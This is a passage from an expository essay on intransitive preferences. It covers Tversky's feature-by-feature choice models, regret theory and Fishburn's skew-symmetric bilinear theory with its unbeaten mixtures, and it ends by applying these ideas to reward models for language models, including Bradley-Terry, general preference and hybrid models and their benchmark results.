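| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Extra components always help a model fit the data it has seen, so Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their answers. In most cases the mixture matched or beat a single set of scores. It gained most on the sacrifice and half-life tasks, and little or nothing on jokes and cities. There is therefore reason for some caution about the component counts. OLMo 3 has nearly five components for cities, where mixtures barely improved prediction, and the fitting method became less reliable with five components in tests on artificial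 data.

The components need not represent different values. For DeepSeek-R1, Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, ranks third in two components and forty-first in the main one, which looks like persistent confusion about the city. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons together could resemble several rankings, and that no evidence beyond the choices themselves has yet confirmed the components.

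A mixture of rankings can fit better than a single ranking and still fit poorly. Song and colleagues tested 20 language models on sets of five gambles. Their criteria included weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model, and they found substantial and systematic violations in many of the language models. They took choice probabilities directly from the models' outputs and varied the temperature, a setting that makes answers more or less random. Temperature can change the result of these tests. Doubling it replaces the odds between two answers with their square root, so a frequency of 3/4 falls to about 0.63. A cycle with 3/4 on every pair would then satisfy the triangle inequality but still violate weak stochastic transitivity.

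### When choices cannot separate the models

Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that some intransitive preferences and some transitive models with random choice predict exactly the same behaviour. In their intransitive model, each option has a value, but the strength of a person's preference for it can also depend on the values of the other options on the menu. She chooses each option with a probability proportional to that strength. In their transitive model, the values do not interact. The person selects the choice probabilities that maximise

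Σ v(a)p(a) - C(p),

where v(a) is the value of option a, p(a) is the probability of choosing it, and C is a convex cost function that can make randomising attractive.

The two models are equivalent if the strengths vary continuously with the values and satisfy cyclic monotonicity. Suppose the values change in steps and end where they started. At each step, each option's old value minus its new value is multiplied by its old choice probability. Cyclic monotonicity requires that the sum of these products over all options and steps is never negative. This implies that raising an option's value, with the others fixed, never makes the person less likely to choose it.

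For preferences that meet these conditions, researchers cannot tell from choice frequencies alone which model is right. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest adding decision times or brain imaging, although this would require further assumptions about how such data relate to preference.

The triangle inequality is still useful despite this result, because the transitive model here is broader than a mixture of rankings. Fosgerau and Rehbeck analyse one menu at a time, so the cost function can differ between menus. Suppose the three flats have equal values, and the cost function favours A when the menu is A and B, B when it is B and C, and C when it is C and A. With the right costs, the tenant chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with frequency 3/4, which no mixture of rankings allows. The model counts as transitive because the values of the flats form a ranking, but the cycle comes entirely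 from the costs.

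## The view that people compare options feature by feature

The tenant's cycle follows from her rule of comparing two flats on rent, size and commute and counting the wins, so it can arise without an error or a change of mind. In several psychological models, real cycles also result from how people compare options.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, distinguished two ways of choosing between options with several features. A person can score each option separately by adding up the values of its features, and then compare the scores. Choosing this way cannot produce a cycle, because the scores put the options in order. Cycles can arise if she instead compares the options one feature at a time and then combines the results.

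Tversky thought comparing options feature by feature was often easier than totalling the value of each option. Comparing two rents is simpler than deciding how much space a low rent is worth. To total the value of two flats with three features each, a tenant has to put six features on a common scale. If she compares the flats feature by feature, she only has to do this for three differences, and she can skip any that are negligible.

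The way people receive information may also affect which method they use. Tversky expected voters to evaluate each candidate as a whole if the candidates each presented all their views at once, but to compare them issue by issue if the campaign took up one issue at a time.

### Tversky's five lotteries

Tversky designed five lotteries, a to e, in which the chance of winning rises as the prize falls. The average payoff also rises, from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e.

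| Lottery | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| a | $5.00 | 7/24 |
| b | $4.75 | 8/24 |
| c | $4.50 | 9/24 |
| d | $4.25 | 10/24 |
| e | $4.00 | 11/24 |

Suppose someone choosing between two lotteries first compares the chances of winning. If they differ by more than a threshold, she takes the lottery with the better chance. Otherwise she ignores the difference and takes the lottery with the larger prize. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

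With a threshold of 2/24, she prefers a to b because their chances differ by only 1/24 and a has the larger prize. She also prefers b to d because their chances differ by 2/24, which does not exceed the threshold, and b has the larger prize. But the chances of a and d differ by 3/24, so she prefers d to a.

Under this rule, she takes the larger prize when two lotteries are one or two rows apart in the table, and the better chance when they are three or four rows apart. Each lottery beats two others and loses to two, so her pairwise preferences do not identify a winner from the full set. Five of the ten sets of three lotteries form cycles, the most that five options allow.

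Any threshold from 1/24 up to, but not including, 4/24 produces at least one cycle. Below 1/24, she always chooses by the chance of winning and ranks e first. At 4/24 or above, she always chooses by the prize and ranks a first.

The rule builds on Luce's semiorders. Suppose the coffee drinker, who notices only differences of more than 200 grains, breaks ties by choosing the cheaper cup, and sweeter cups are slightly cheaper. She will then prefer cup 150 to cup 0 and cup 300 to cup 150, but still prefer cup 0 to cup 300, so the tie-breaking turns her intransitive indifference into a cycle of preferences.

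People can have good reasons to ignore small differences. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore chooses the more experienced applicant unless the scores differ by more than three points. In the lottery experiment, Tversky showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, without numbers, which made small differences hard to judge. Some of the students chose much as the rule predicts, although researchers dispute whether noise could explain the results.

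Tversky also described a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089. He adds power steering for $78, which seems negligible next to the price of the car. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. After several more additions, the car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic car, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

Unlike a list of preferences, the rule applies to new options. If Tversky had added a sixth lottery with a 12/24 chance of winning $3.75, someone with a threshold of 2/24 would prefer it to a, b and c, but not to d or e. The rule is also restrictive, since varying the threshold produces only five of the 1,024 possible patterns of preference over the original lotteries.

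A later model, the priority heuristic of Brandstätter and colleagues (2006), is even less flexible. *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences* (Guo, 2018) explains that people using this rule compare the smallest payoffs first, then the chances of receiving them, and finally the largest payoffs. They decide by the chances if these differ by at least 10 percentage points, or 2.4/24. For Tversky's lotteries, the rule allows only one set of ten preferences, the same set that a threshold of 2/24 gives.

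### Letting advantages offset one another

Someone who uses the lexicographic semiorder never weighs a better chance against a larger prize. She prefers d to a because d has the better chance, and she would still prefer d if the prize for a were a million dollars. This makes the rule hard to believe as a general account of choice.

Tversky's second model, the additive difference model, lets advantages on one feature compensate for disadvantages on another. A person prefers X to Y exactly when

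φ₁(u₁(x₁) - u₁(y₁)) + ... + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) - uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Here x₁ is X's level on the first feature, such as its rent, and u₁ converts that level into a subjective value. The difference function φ₁ determines how much weight a difference in value receives. Each difference function is continuous and increases with the difference. It satisfies φ(-d) = -φ(d), so an advantage for X counts as much as the corresponding disadvantage for Y.

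This model can also produce the cycle in Tversky's lotteries. Suppose that for two lotteries d rows apart, an advantage in the prize has weight 2.5d and an advantage in the chance of winning has weight d².

| Rows apart | Weight of larger prize | Weight of better chance | Preferred lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | Larger prize |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | Larger prize |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 | Better chance |
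| 4 | 10 | 16 | Better chance |

These are the same ten preferences as before, but now she uses all the information about both lotteries. If lottery a's prize rose above $5.15, its advantage over d would have a weight of more than 9, and she would switch to a. We cannot tell from her original ten preferences whether she would switch, because both models fit them equally well.

Tversky noted that the lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case of the additive difference model, in which a difference function stays at zero until the difference exceeds the threshold.

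Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues explain in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) why it matters which model is right. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, assumes that people simplify gambles and then score each one. If Tversky's participants ignored small differences, their cycles could come from the simplifying stage, and the theory's scoring rule could still be correct. If they weighed all the differences against one another, the cycles would come from the evaluation stage, and the scoring rule could not explain them.

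### When the additive difference model is transitive

Tversky proved that the answer depends on the number of features:

- With one feature, the model is always transitive.
- With two, it is transitive if and only if the difference functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more, it is transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, meaning that doubling a difference doubles its weight.

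In the lottery example, one function is linear and the other is a square, so they differ by more than a change of unit. If both were squares, the person would prefer the lottery with the larger advantage after the change of unit, because squaring two advantages does not change which is larger. Her preferences would therefore form a ranking.

With three features, one advantage may have to outweigh two others together, so the shape of the function matters. Suppose the tenant gives each flat 3 points for being best on a feature, 2 for being second and 1 for being worst. Flat A leads B by one point on rent and one on commute, but trails by two on size. If the functions are linear with equal slopes, these differences cancel, and A and B tie. If the weight of a difference is its square root, A's two small advantages count for 2 in total and B's large one for about 1.4, so she prefers A. The same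 calculation puts B over C and C over A, which gives her original cycle. If the weight is the square of the difference, B's advantage over A counts for 4 against A's 2, and the cycle is reversed.

When all the functions are linear, comparing options feature by feature gives the same choices as adding up the value of each option separately, so the model reduces to an ordinary utility function. Tversky's result implies that if there are at least three features, a person who departs even slightly from linear weighting will have intransitive preferences among some options, though these may be hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions.

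Tversky also proposed a version for choices that vary from one occasion to the next, in which the probability of choosing X over Y rises with the sum in the formula. Under this model, with three or more features, anyone who satisfies weak stochastic transitivity across all options must also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Jim's second adviser, with frequencies of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70, satisfies only the weak condition for her three meeting places. If the model described her, she would have to violate the weak condition for some other set of options.

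### Regret theory

In regret theory, the features that people compare are possible states of the world. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed the theory in 1982, and David Bell proposed it independently the same year in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Bell suggested that expected utility theory may seem to fail because money alone does not fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns that another choice would have paid more may feel regret, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid it.

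Consider three lotteries whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

For each state, regret theory compares what a person gets with what she would have got from the other lottery. She prefers A to B exactly when

Σ πₛψ(aₛ, bₛ) > 0,

where πₛ is the probability of state s, and aₛ and bₛ are the payoffs of A and B in that state. The function ψ measures the balance of regret and rejoicing, and ψ(y,x) = -ψ(x,y).

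The key assumption is regret aversion, which means that large differences in payoffs get more than proportional weight. For payoffs x > y > z, it requires ψ(x,z) > ψ(x,y) + ψ(y,z), where ψ is the weight given to the difference between two payoffs. In one simple case, this weight is the square of the difference.

In state 1, B pays 2 more than A, and this difference has a weight of 4. In each of the other states A pays 1 more, for a combined weight of 2. She therefore prefers B to A. C pays 2 more than B in state 2 and 1 less in the others, so she prefers C to B. A pays 2 more than C in state 3 and 1 less in the others, so she prefers A to C. Any function with regret aversion gives the same cycle.

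All three lotteries offer equal chances of 1, 2 and 3. Any theory that scores each lottery only by its payoffs and their probabilities therefore ranks them equally. Expected utility theory, for example, gives each a score of (u(1) + u(2) + u(3))/3. Regret theory distinguishes them because its comparisons also depend on which payoffs occur together.

This account predicts how her preferences would change if the setup changed, which a list of her preferences would not. If a separate draw decided each lottery's payoff, the results would be independent. Whichever of two lotteries she chose, she would be as likely to get 3 while missing 1 as to get 1 while missing 3, so she would be indifferent and the cycle would disappear. If the lotteries still shared one draw but she learned that state 3 was impossible, she would rank C first, B second and A third.

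A person who chose the lottery that paid more in more states would have the opposite cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Guo describes this majority rule as a special case of regret theory in which differences of all sizes have the same weight. It is the tenant's rule applied to states instead of criteria, and it violates regret aversion.

The example also shows why preferences in regret theory are transitive only in a special case. With any payoffs x > y > z in place of 3, 2 and 1, all three comparisons depend on the same quantity, ψ(x,z) - ψ(x,y) - ψ(y,z), and she has a cycle whenever it is not zero. If it is zero for every set of three payoffs, ψ(x,y) is the difference between two utilities, and regret theory reduces to expected utility theory.

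Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal published a general theorem to this effect in 2011. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (Chang and Liu, 2024) gives counterexamples to a proposition in the same paper, that anyone with transitive and continuous regret-based preferences must be indifferent between lotteries with the same distribution. The argument from the three lotteries does not rely on that proposition.

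Regret theory resembles the redescription of Maurice's options because the value of an outcome depends on the alternative. Getting 1, for example, is worse when the alternative would have paid 3. But ψ applies the same weights to every choice, so the weights inferred from one set of choices can be inconsistent with another set.

It also addresses Baccelli and Mongin's objection that relabelling the zero prize in the Allais paradox ignores regrets on the other side. In that paradox, many people prefer 100 million francs for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of 500 million to an 11 percent chance of 100 million. Suppose, counting in hundreds of millions, that ψ(1,0) is 11 and ψ(5,1) is 1. The certain prize is then preferred in the first choice, because 1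 percent of 11 exceeds 10 percent of 1. If the second pair of gambles is decided by separate draws, the chance of 500 million is preferred whenever ψ(5,0) is above about 12.1. Expected utility theory requires ψ(5,0) to be exactly 12, while regret aversion only requires it to be more than 12. Regret theory therefore allows the paradox only if regret aversion is strong enough.

Regret depends on what people expect to find out. In Guo's example, someone who leaves her umbrella at home will learn from the weather whether she should have taken it. But a person who turns down a gamble may never learn what it would have paid. Humphrey's 2004 version of regret theory uses one function when the result of the chosen option reveals the state of the world and another when it doesn't.

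Regret theory also needs an addition before it can predict choices among more than two acts. In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derived a form of the theory for pairs of acts, using axioms close to Leonard Savage's for expected utility theory but without transitivity. To cover larger sets of acts, Sugden let the preference between two acts depend on which acts were available.

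### What the models exclude

Regret theory allows cycles, but it does not allow a person to prefer a lottery that is worse in every state. If A pays more than B in every state, every term in the sum favours A, so the person must prefer A.

Tversky's models exclude some ordinary behaviour if the features are chances and prizes. Suppose G pays $100 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while H pays $50 with probability p and otherwise $20. Someone who cares only about the average payoff prefers H when p is 10 percent and G when p is 90 percent. Neither model allows this switch, because p is the same for both gambles and so doesn't affect a feature-by-feature comparison. Regret theory allows it because it weights each state according to its probability.

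The additive difference model also excludes incomplete preferences, since the sum for any pair is positive, negative or zero. *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2002) points out that the model also requires preferences within each feature to be transitive. This rules out Schumm's Christmas ornaments example, in which the red ball in box 1 is preferred to the one in box 2 but both tie with the one in box 3. If difference functions always rise, the two ties mean that all three red balls have the same value, so the first could not be preferred to the second.

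A weaker version of the model allows difference functions to be flat over small differences. The red balls in boxes 1, 2 and 3 could then have values of 2, 0 and 1, and differences of 1 or less would be too small to matter. Similar values for the green and blue balls would reproduce her whole cycle.

If these models are generalised far enough, they can no longer be tested. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider a model that can assign any number to each pair of levels on a feature and combine those numbers with any function. When there are finitely or countably many options, this model fits every possible preference relation, including one in which an option is not at least as good as itself.

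## The view that preference attaches a number to each pair of options

A modeller can also leave out the features and use a pair function, r, which gives a number to each pair of options directly. r(x, y) is positive if the person prefers x to y, negative if she prefers y to x, and zero if she is indifferent. This number, called the margin, measures the strength of the preference. With a utility function, the margin is u(x) - u(y), so the margins around any loop of options add up to zero. A pair function doesn't have this restriction, so all three margins in a three-option cycle can be positive.

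Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, used a function of this kind to build a theory of demand for shoppers with intransitive preferences. Youmbi writes out Shafer's example, in which x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts of three goods in bundle x:

r(x, y) = √(x₂/y₁) - √(y₂/x₁) + ln x₃ - ln y₃.

Only the third good contributes a fixed amount. The second good in one bundle counts for less if the other bundle has a lot of the first good. Swapping x and y changes only the sign of r, a property called skew-symmetry.

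This shopper prefers bundle X to Y by a margin of about 0.11, Y to Z by about 0.18, and Z to X by about 0.21, so her preferences form a cycle.

| Bundle | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Y | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the shop sold only these bundles, she would prefer another to whichever one she chose. But shoppers can usually buy amounts in between. Suppose that each good costs $1 and she has $16. She can buy 4, 4 and 8 units, and she prefers no other affordable bundle to this one. At this bundle, spending more on any of the goods raises r at the same rate, 1/8 per dollar, and the returns diminish, so she cannot do better by moving money between goods. Shafer showed that solving a constrained maximum problem of this sort gives the demand of a class of intransitive consumers.

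Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, report a more general result of Shafer's, that every complete and continuous preference relation over bundles has a skew-symmetric pair function. They also ask which purchases a pair function can explain if it must rise with the amount of each good. In one of their examples, a shopper buys three bundles, each for 22. She buys the first when the second would have cost 13, the second when the third would have cost 13, and the third when the first would have cost 13. No utility function that rises with the amounts can explain these purchases, but such a pair function can. It cannot explain a direct reversal, in which she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, and buys the other when the first was cheaper.

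### Fishburn's theory of lotteries

Choices between pairs of options reveal the signs of the margins but not their sizes. If the tenant's margins were 5, 5 and 5 instead of 1, 2 and 3, she would still make the same choice from each pair. Peter Fishburn's theory gives the sizes a meaning by extending the pair function to lotteries. Fishburn credits Germain Kreweras with first describing the representation in 1961. Fishburn supplied axioms for it two decades later.

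The theory uses a skew-symmetric bilinear function, usually shortened to SSB. A person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when φ(p, q) > 0, where

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a, b).

The sum runs over every pair of options a and b, and p(a) is the chance that lottery p gives option a. So φ(p, q) is the average margin between an option drawn from p and one drawn independently from q.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that a small enough change in the chances does not undo a strict preference. Independence means that a person prefers lottery p to lottery q exactly when she prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery to the same coin toss between q and that third lottery.

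Fishburn's theory keeps completeness and continuity but drops transitivity and independence. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove that the axioms of convexity and symmetry are enough to replace the two dropped axioms. Convexity implies that if someone prefers both lotteries p and q to a lottery r, she also prefers any mixture of p and q to r. Symmetry requires that swapping two lotteries reverses the sign of the preference's strength but not its size. Brandl and Brandt quote Fishburn as "a bit uncertain" whether symmetry is a convention or a testable hypothesis.

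Without symmetry, odd preferences remain possible. Brandl and Brandt describe someone choosing between lotteries that yield either a or b. She prefers one lottery to another only if the first gives a more than a 2/3 chance and the second gives it less than 1/3. She is indifferent between a 90 percent and a 50 percent chance of a, and between 50 and 10 percent, but prefers 90 percent to 10. No SSB function can represent these preferences. With only two options, φ(p, q) equals φ(a, b) times the difference between the chances of a under p and q, so any preferences the function represents must be transitive.

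If transitivity and independence also hold, the function takes the form φ(p, q) = u(p) - u(q), where u(p) is the expected utility of p. Adding only transitivity gives weighted linear utility, which Soo Hong Chew proposed in 1983. It divides a lottery's expected utility by a weight that also depends on the lottery.

The three lotteries from the discussion of regret theory all offer equal chances of 1, 2 and 3, so φ makes them tie when they are treated as independent draws. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, extend the theory to lotteries that depend on the same event. Their version can produce the cycle because it applies φ in each state and weights the results by the states' probabilities.

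### Margins of 1, 2 and 3

Suppose the tenant's margin is 1 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 3 for C over A. The table gives the margin of the flat in each row over the flat in each column.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | -3 |
| B | -1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | -2 | 0 |

Her choices among lotteries could reveal these sizes. A lottery that gives A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3 has a margin of 2/3 × 1 - 1/3 × 2 = 0 over B, so she is indifferent between the lottery and B. This indifference shows that the margin of B over C is twice that of A over B. She is also indifferent between A and a lottery that gives B with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, which shows that the margin of C over A is three times that of A over B.

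Under SSB theory, these two answers imply that she is indifferent between C and a lottery that gives A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5. If she isn't, no SSB function fits her preferences, so the theory can be wrong even about someone whose cycle it allows.

Each flat loses to another, but now consider a lottery that gives A, B and C with probabilities 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6. Its margins over the three flats are:

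- over A, (2 × 0 - 3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/6 = 0
- over B, (2 × 1 + 3 × 0 - 1 × 2)/6 = 0
- over C, (-2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/6 = 0

It ties with every flat. Its margin over any lottery is an average of its margins over the flats, so it ties with every lottery too, and nothing beats it. An equal chance of each flat lacks this property, because B beats that lottery by a margin of 1/3.

In a cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. If the margin of C over A rose from 3 to 10, the weights of A, B and C would become 2/13, 10/13 and 1/13. The change would raise B's weight rather than C's, because C would beat A by more and only B beats C.

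An unbeaten mixture always exists when there are finitely many options. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each name a mixture, p and q, and the second pays the first φ(p, q). Let v be the most that the first player can guarantee herself. Since φ is skew-symmetric, the second player is in the same position with the signs reversed, so the lowest payment to which he can hold her is -v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, these two amounts are equal, so v = -v and v must be zero. Some mixture therefore guarantees at least zero against every other, which means that no mixture beats it.

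When the number of options is odd, part of the answer follows from algebra, without the minimax theorem. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that the determinant of a skew-symmetric table of odd size is zero, because it equals its own negative. Some set of weights, not all zero, therefore gives a margin of zero against every option. In a cycle of three, these weights all have the same sign and can be rescaled into probabilities. In larger tables they may have mixed signs, so the theorem is still needed.

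*Continuous SSB representation of preferences* (Pištěk, 2018) proves that an unbeaten mixture also exists when there are infinitely many options, in a continuous version of the theory.

### Is it acceptable to choose at random?

In Fishburn's theory, someone with intransitive preferences needs to randomise only if every option loses to some other. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026), which studies the same mixtures in voting, notes that a single option is an unbeaten mixture exactly when no other option beats it. Someone with a cycle among her three worst flats can therefore choose the best one without a lottery.

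A person who chooses unbeaten mixtures is also consistent in two ways that theorists usually associate with transitive preferences. If she chooses a mixture from a set, she also chooses it from any subset that contains it. If she chooses it from each of two sets, she also chooses it from the set of all mixtures of their members. Brandl and Brandt prove that choices among mixtures meet both conditions exactly when some continuous and convex preference relation explains them, and this relation need not be transitive.

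Whichever flat the tenant's lottery gives her, she would then rather have another, so she has to commit in advance to accepting the result. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because she randomises only among options that are equally good. Brandl and Brandt point out that someone who holds the unbeaten mixture is not tempted to exchange it for anything else, but this is true only before the draw.

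It is also a weak recommendation, since the mixture ties with everything. The tenant does not prefer the mixture to A, even though A loses to C. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (Becker, Brandt and Rammohan, 2026) gives an example in which such wide indifference prevents any assignment from being both efficient and free of envy. Three people divide three objects by lottery. Two of them rank the objects a, b, c. The third prefers b to a and a to c but is indifferent between b and c, so an even chance of b or c ties with everything for her. The others would gain if she took c for certain, and she wouldn't mind, but she would then envy their lotteries. The paper does prove that there is always an envy-free assignment that cannot be changed to make everyone strictly better off.

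A mixture can also consist of shares of time or money instead of probabilities. The tenant could rent A for four months of the year, B for six and C for two, if shares of a year affect her preferences in the same way that probabilities do in the theory. This leaves out the cost of moving three times a year. Brandl and Brandt apply the idea to 100 delegates who are dividing a budget among four departments. The majority preferences over four proposals contain a cycle, and every proposal loses to another. The unbeaten mixture is one sixth proposal A, one sixth B and two thirds C, which gives 25 percent of the budget to education, 26.7 to transport, 30 to health and 18.3 to the military. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their example leaves out diminishing returns and any dependence of one department on another.

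### Separating the ranking from the circle

Scores could express some of the information in the tenant's margins. Her margins around the cycle average 2, and subtracting 2 from each leaves -1, 0 and 1.

| Comparison | Margin | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| B over C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The ranking part adds up to zero around the cycle, so scores for the flats can reproduce it, such as 0 for A and 1 each for B and C. The circular part is the same for every comparison and favours no flat overall.

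*The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) makes this split for majority margins, using a method that electrical engineers apply to currents in a circuit. There is only one way to make the split. In voting, the ranking part depends on the candidates' Borda counts, the points they earn for their places in the voters' rankings. For the tenant, the corresponding quantity is a flat's average margin against all three flats, with its margin against itself counted as zero. This average is -2/3 for A and 1/3 for both B and C.

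A cycle appears when the circular part outweighs the ranking part in every comparison. The tenant's preferences form a cycle because the circular part, 2, is larger than the 1 by which the ranking part favours B over A. If the ranking part were -3, 0 and 3, her margins would be -1, 2 and 5, and she would rank the flats B, C, A.

The circular part can therefore be positive even when the preferences contain no cycle. Someone who ranks A above B above C, with every margin equal to 1, has margins of 1, 1 and -1 going from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Their average is 1/3, so she has a small circular part, but the ranking part outweighs it. Zwicker uses this to explain Condorcet's voting cycle. Each of the three voters has a consistent ranking and a small circular part, and when their preferences are added, the ranking parts cancel while the circular parts accumulate. The circular part is zero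 only when each margin equals the difference between the two options' scores, as in expected utility theory, which is a stronger condition than transitivity.

The ranking part and the unbeaten mixture can also favour different options. C ties for the best average margin but has the smallest weight in the mixture, while A has the worst average and twice C's weight. The average counts each opponent equally, so it also depends on which options are available. If the tenant finds a second flat identical to B, C's average falls to -1/4, level with A's, and the two B flats lead with 1/4 each. In the unbeaten mixture, the two B flats share B's original weight of one half, and the weights of A and C stay the same.

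### Vectors in place of scores

Developers of language models often fit Bradley-Terry scores to people's comparisons of answers. In the fitted model, the log-odds that people choose one answer over another are the difference between the two scores, so this pair function has no circular part.

A model that reads both answers together can represent a cycle, but it has to process every pair, and its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed the general preference model, which reads each answer once and gives it a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version each vector has two coordinates, and the margin of x over y is

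s(x, y) = x₁y₂ - x₂y₁.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (-2, -3) for C reproduce the tenant's margins exactly. For example, the margin of C over A is -2 × 0 - (-3) × 1 = 3.

If each answer's vector is drawn as an arrow from a common point, one answer beats another when the second arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from the first. The three arrows here spread all the way around the circle, so each beats the next one anticlockwise. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (score, 1). Those arrows all point into the same half of the plane, so they cannot form a cycle. The mixture of A, B and C with weights 2/6, 3/6 and 1/6 is unbeaten because its average vector is (0, 0), which ties with everything.

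With longer vectors, the margin is the sum of several such comparisons, each using its own pair of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough vectors can reproduce any skew-symmetric table of margins. For ten answers, their construction uses ten coordinates per answer, or 100 numbers to replace 45 margins. Practical models save space by using only a few coordinates, and they can predict margins for answers they have not seen, which a list of margins cannot do. Zhang and colleagues report nearly perfect accuracy on artificial cyclic preferences, where the Bradley-Terry model did no better than guessing.

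The unbeaten mixture suits language models because they already draw their answers at random from a distribution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) aims for such a mixture, which machine learning researchers call a minimax winner or von Neumann winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes it as a goal for alignment, using the voting theory term "maximal lottery". An individual user still receives only one answer, and other answers may beat it.

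The choice of pair function affects the resulting mixture. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses 2P - 1, where P is the probability that one answer beats the other, while Zhang and colleagues use the log-odds. Suppose A beats B 65 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent and C beats A 95 percent. With 2P - 1, the margins are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which give A, B and C weights of 33, 50 and 17 percent. With log-odds, the weights are about 28, 59 and 13 percent. Both functions agree on every pairwise preference, so the preferences don't determine which mixture is right.

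It is also unclear whose preferences the margins describe. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, note that P could be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers an answer, but argue that developers should treat it as one decision maker's degree of confidence. Under the first reading, a cycle may exist only in the pooled data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying the different types of annotator behind such data requires rankings of three or more answers, because pairwise comparisons cannot do it.

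### A separate score for the ranking

Huang, Li and colleagues identify a weakness in the general preference model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (May 2026). People may have a cycle among three answers and still agree that a fourth is better than all of them, which the model cannot represent with two coordinates. In the tenant example, the vector 2A + 3B + C is zero, so flat D's margin over it must also be zero. But that margin equals twice D's margin over A, plus three times its margin over B, plus its margin over C, which would be positive if D beat all three flats. Four coordinates are enough for some examples of this kind, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle.

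Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(x, y) = r(x) - r(y) + c(x, y),

where r is the score and c is the margin from the vectors. A high enough score lets D beat the others whatever cycle they form. The design follows the split into ranking and circular parts.

Huang and colleagues first tested the hybrid on artificial preferences with one dominant answer and a cycle among three others. In every model that learned the task, accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50 to 75 percent and then towards 100. Three of the six pairs involve the dominant answer, so a model that has learned only those pairs and guesses on the rest should score 75 percent. The hybrid finished the first stage sooner than a general preference model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. The model with two coordinates never learned the cycle.

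They then trained the models on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. The table gives average accuracy, and the last two columns use the better of two vector lengths.

| Underlying language model | Bradley-Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
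| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The gains are small. With Llama, two of the changes that Huang and colleagues made to check their design raised the hybrid's accuracy with longer vectors by 0.37 and 0.58 points, so a gain of 0.85 points is not much larger than the effect of incidental choices. They emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several correct answers, but with either language model it leads the best rival there by 1/102, the smallest possible difference in score and apparently a single question.

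The benchmark also has designated correct answers, so it contains no cycles, and a better score could come from the extra flexibility of the vectors. The two parts of the hybrid are not fully separate either. The circular part should average to zero for every answer, which requires the average vector to be zero. In one trained model, where every vector has length 1, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, -0.51). They acknowledge that the circular part may therefore contain some of the ranking.

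Huang and colleagues also used the hybrid to train language models to give better answers. Training starts with the ranking part alone and gradually brings in the circular part. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, this method reached a win rate of 46.8 percent with Gemma as the preference model, compared with 42.1 percent for the general preference model and 40.9 percent for Bradley-Terry under an older training method. The gradual schedule helped less consistently. At one stage of training with Llama, a fixed hybrid scored 8.42 on a conversation test, while the scheduled version scored 8.14.

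### Training on several dimensions at once

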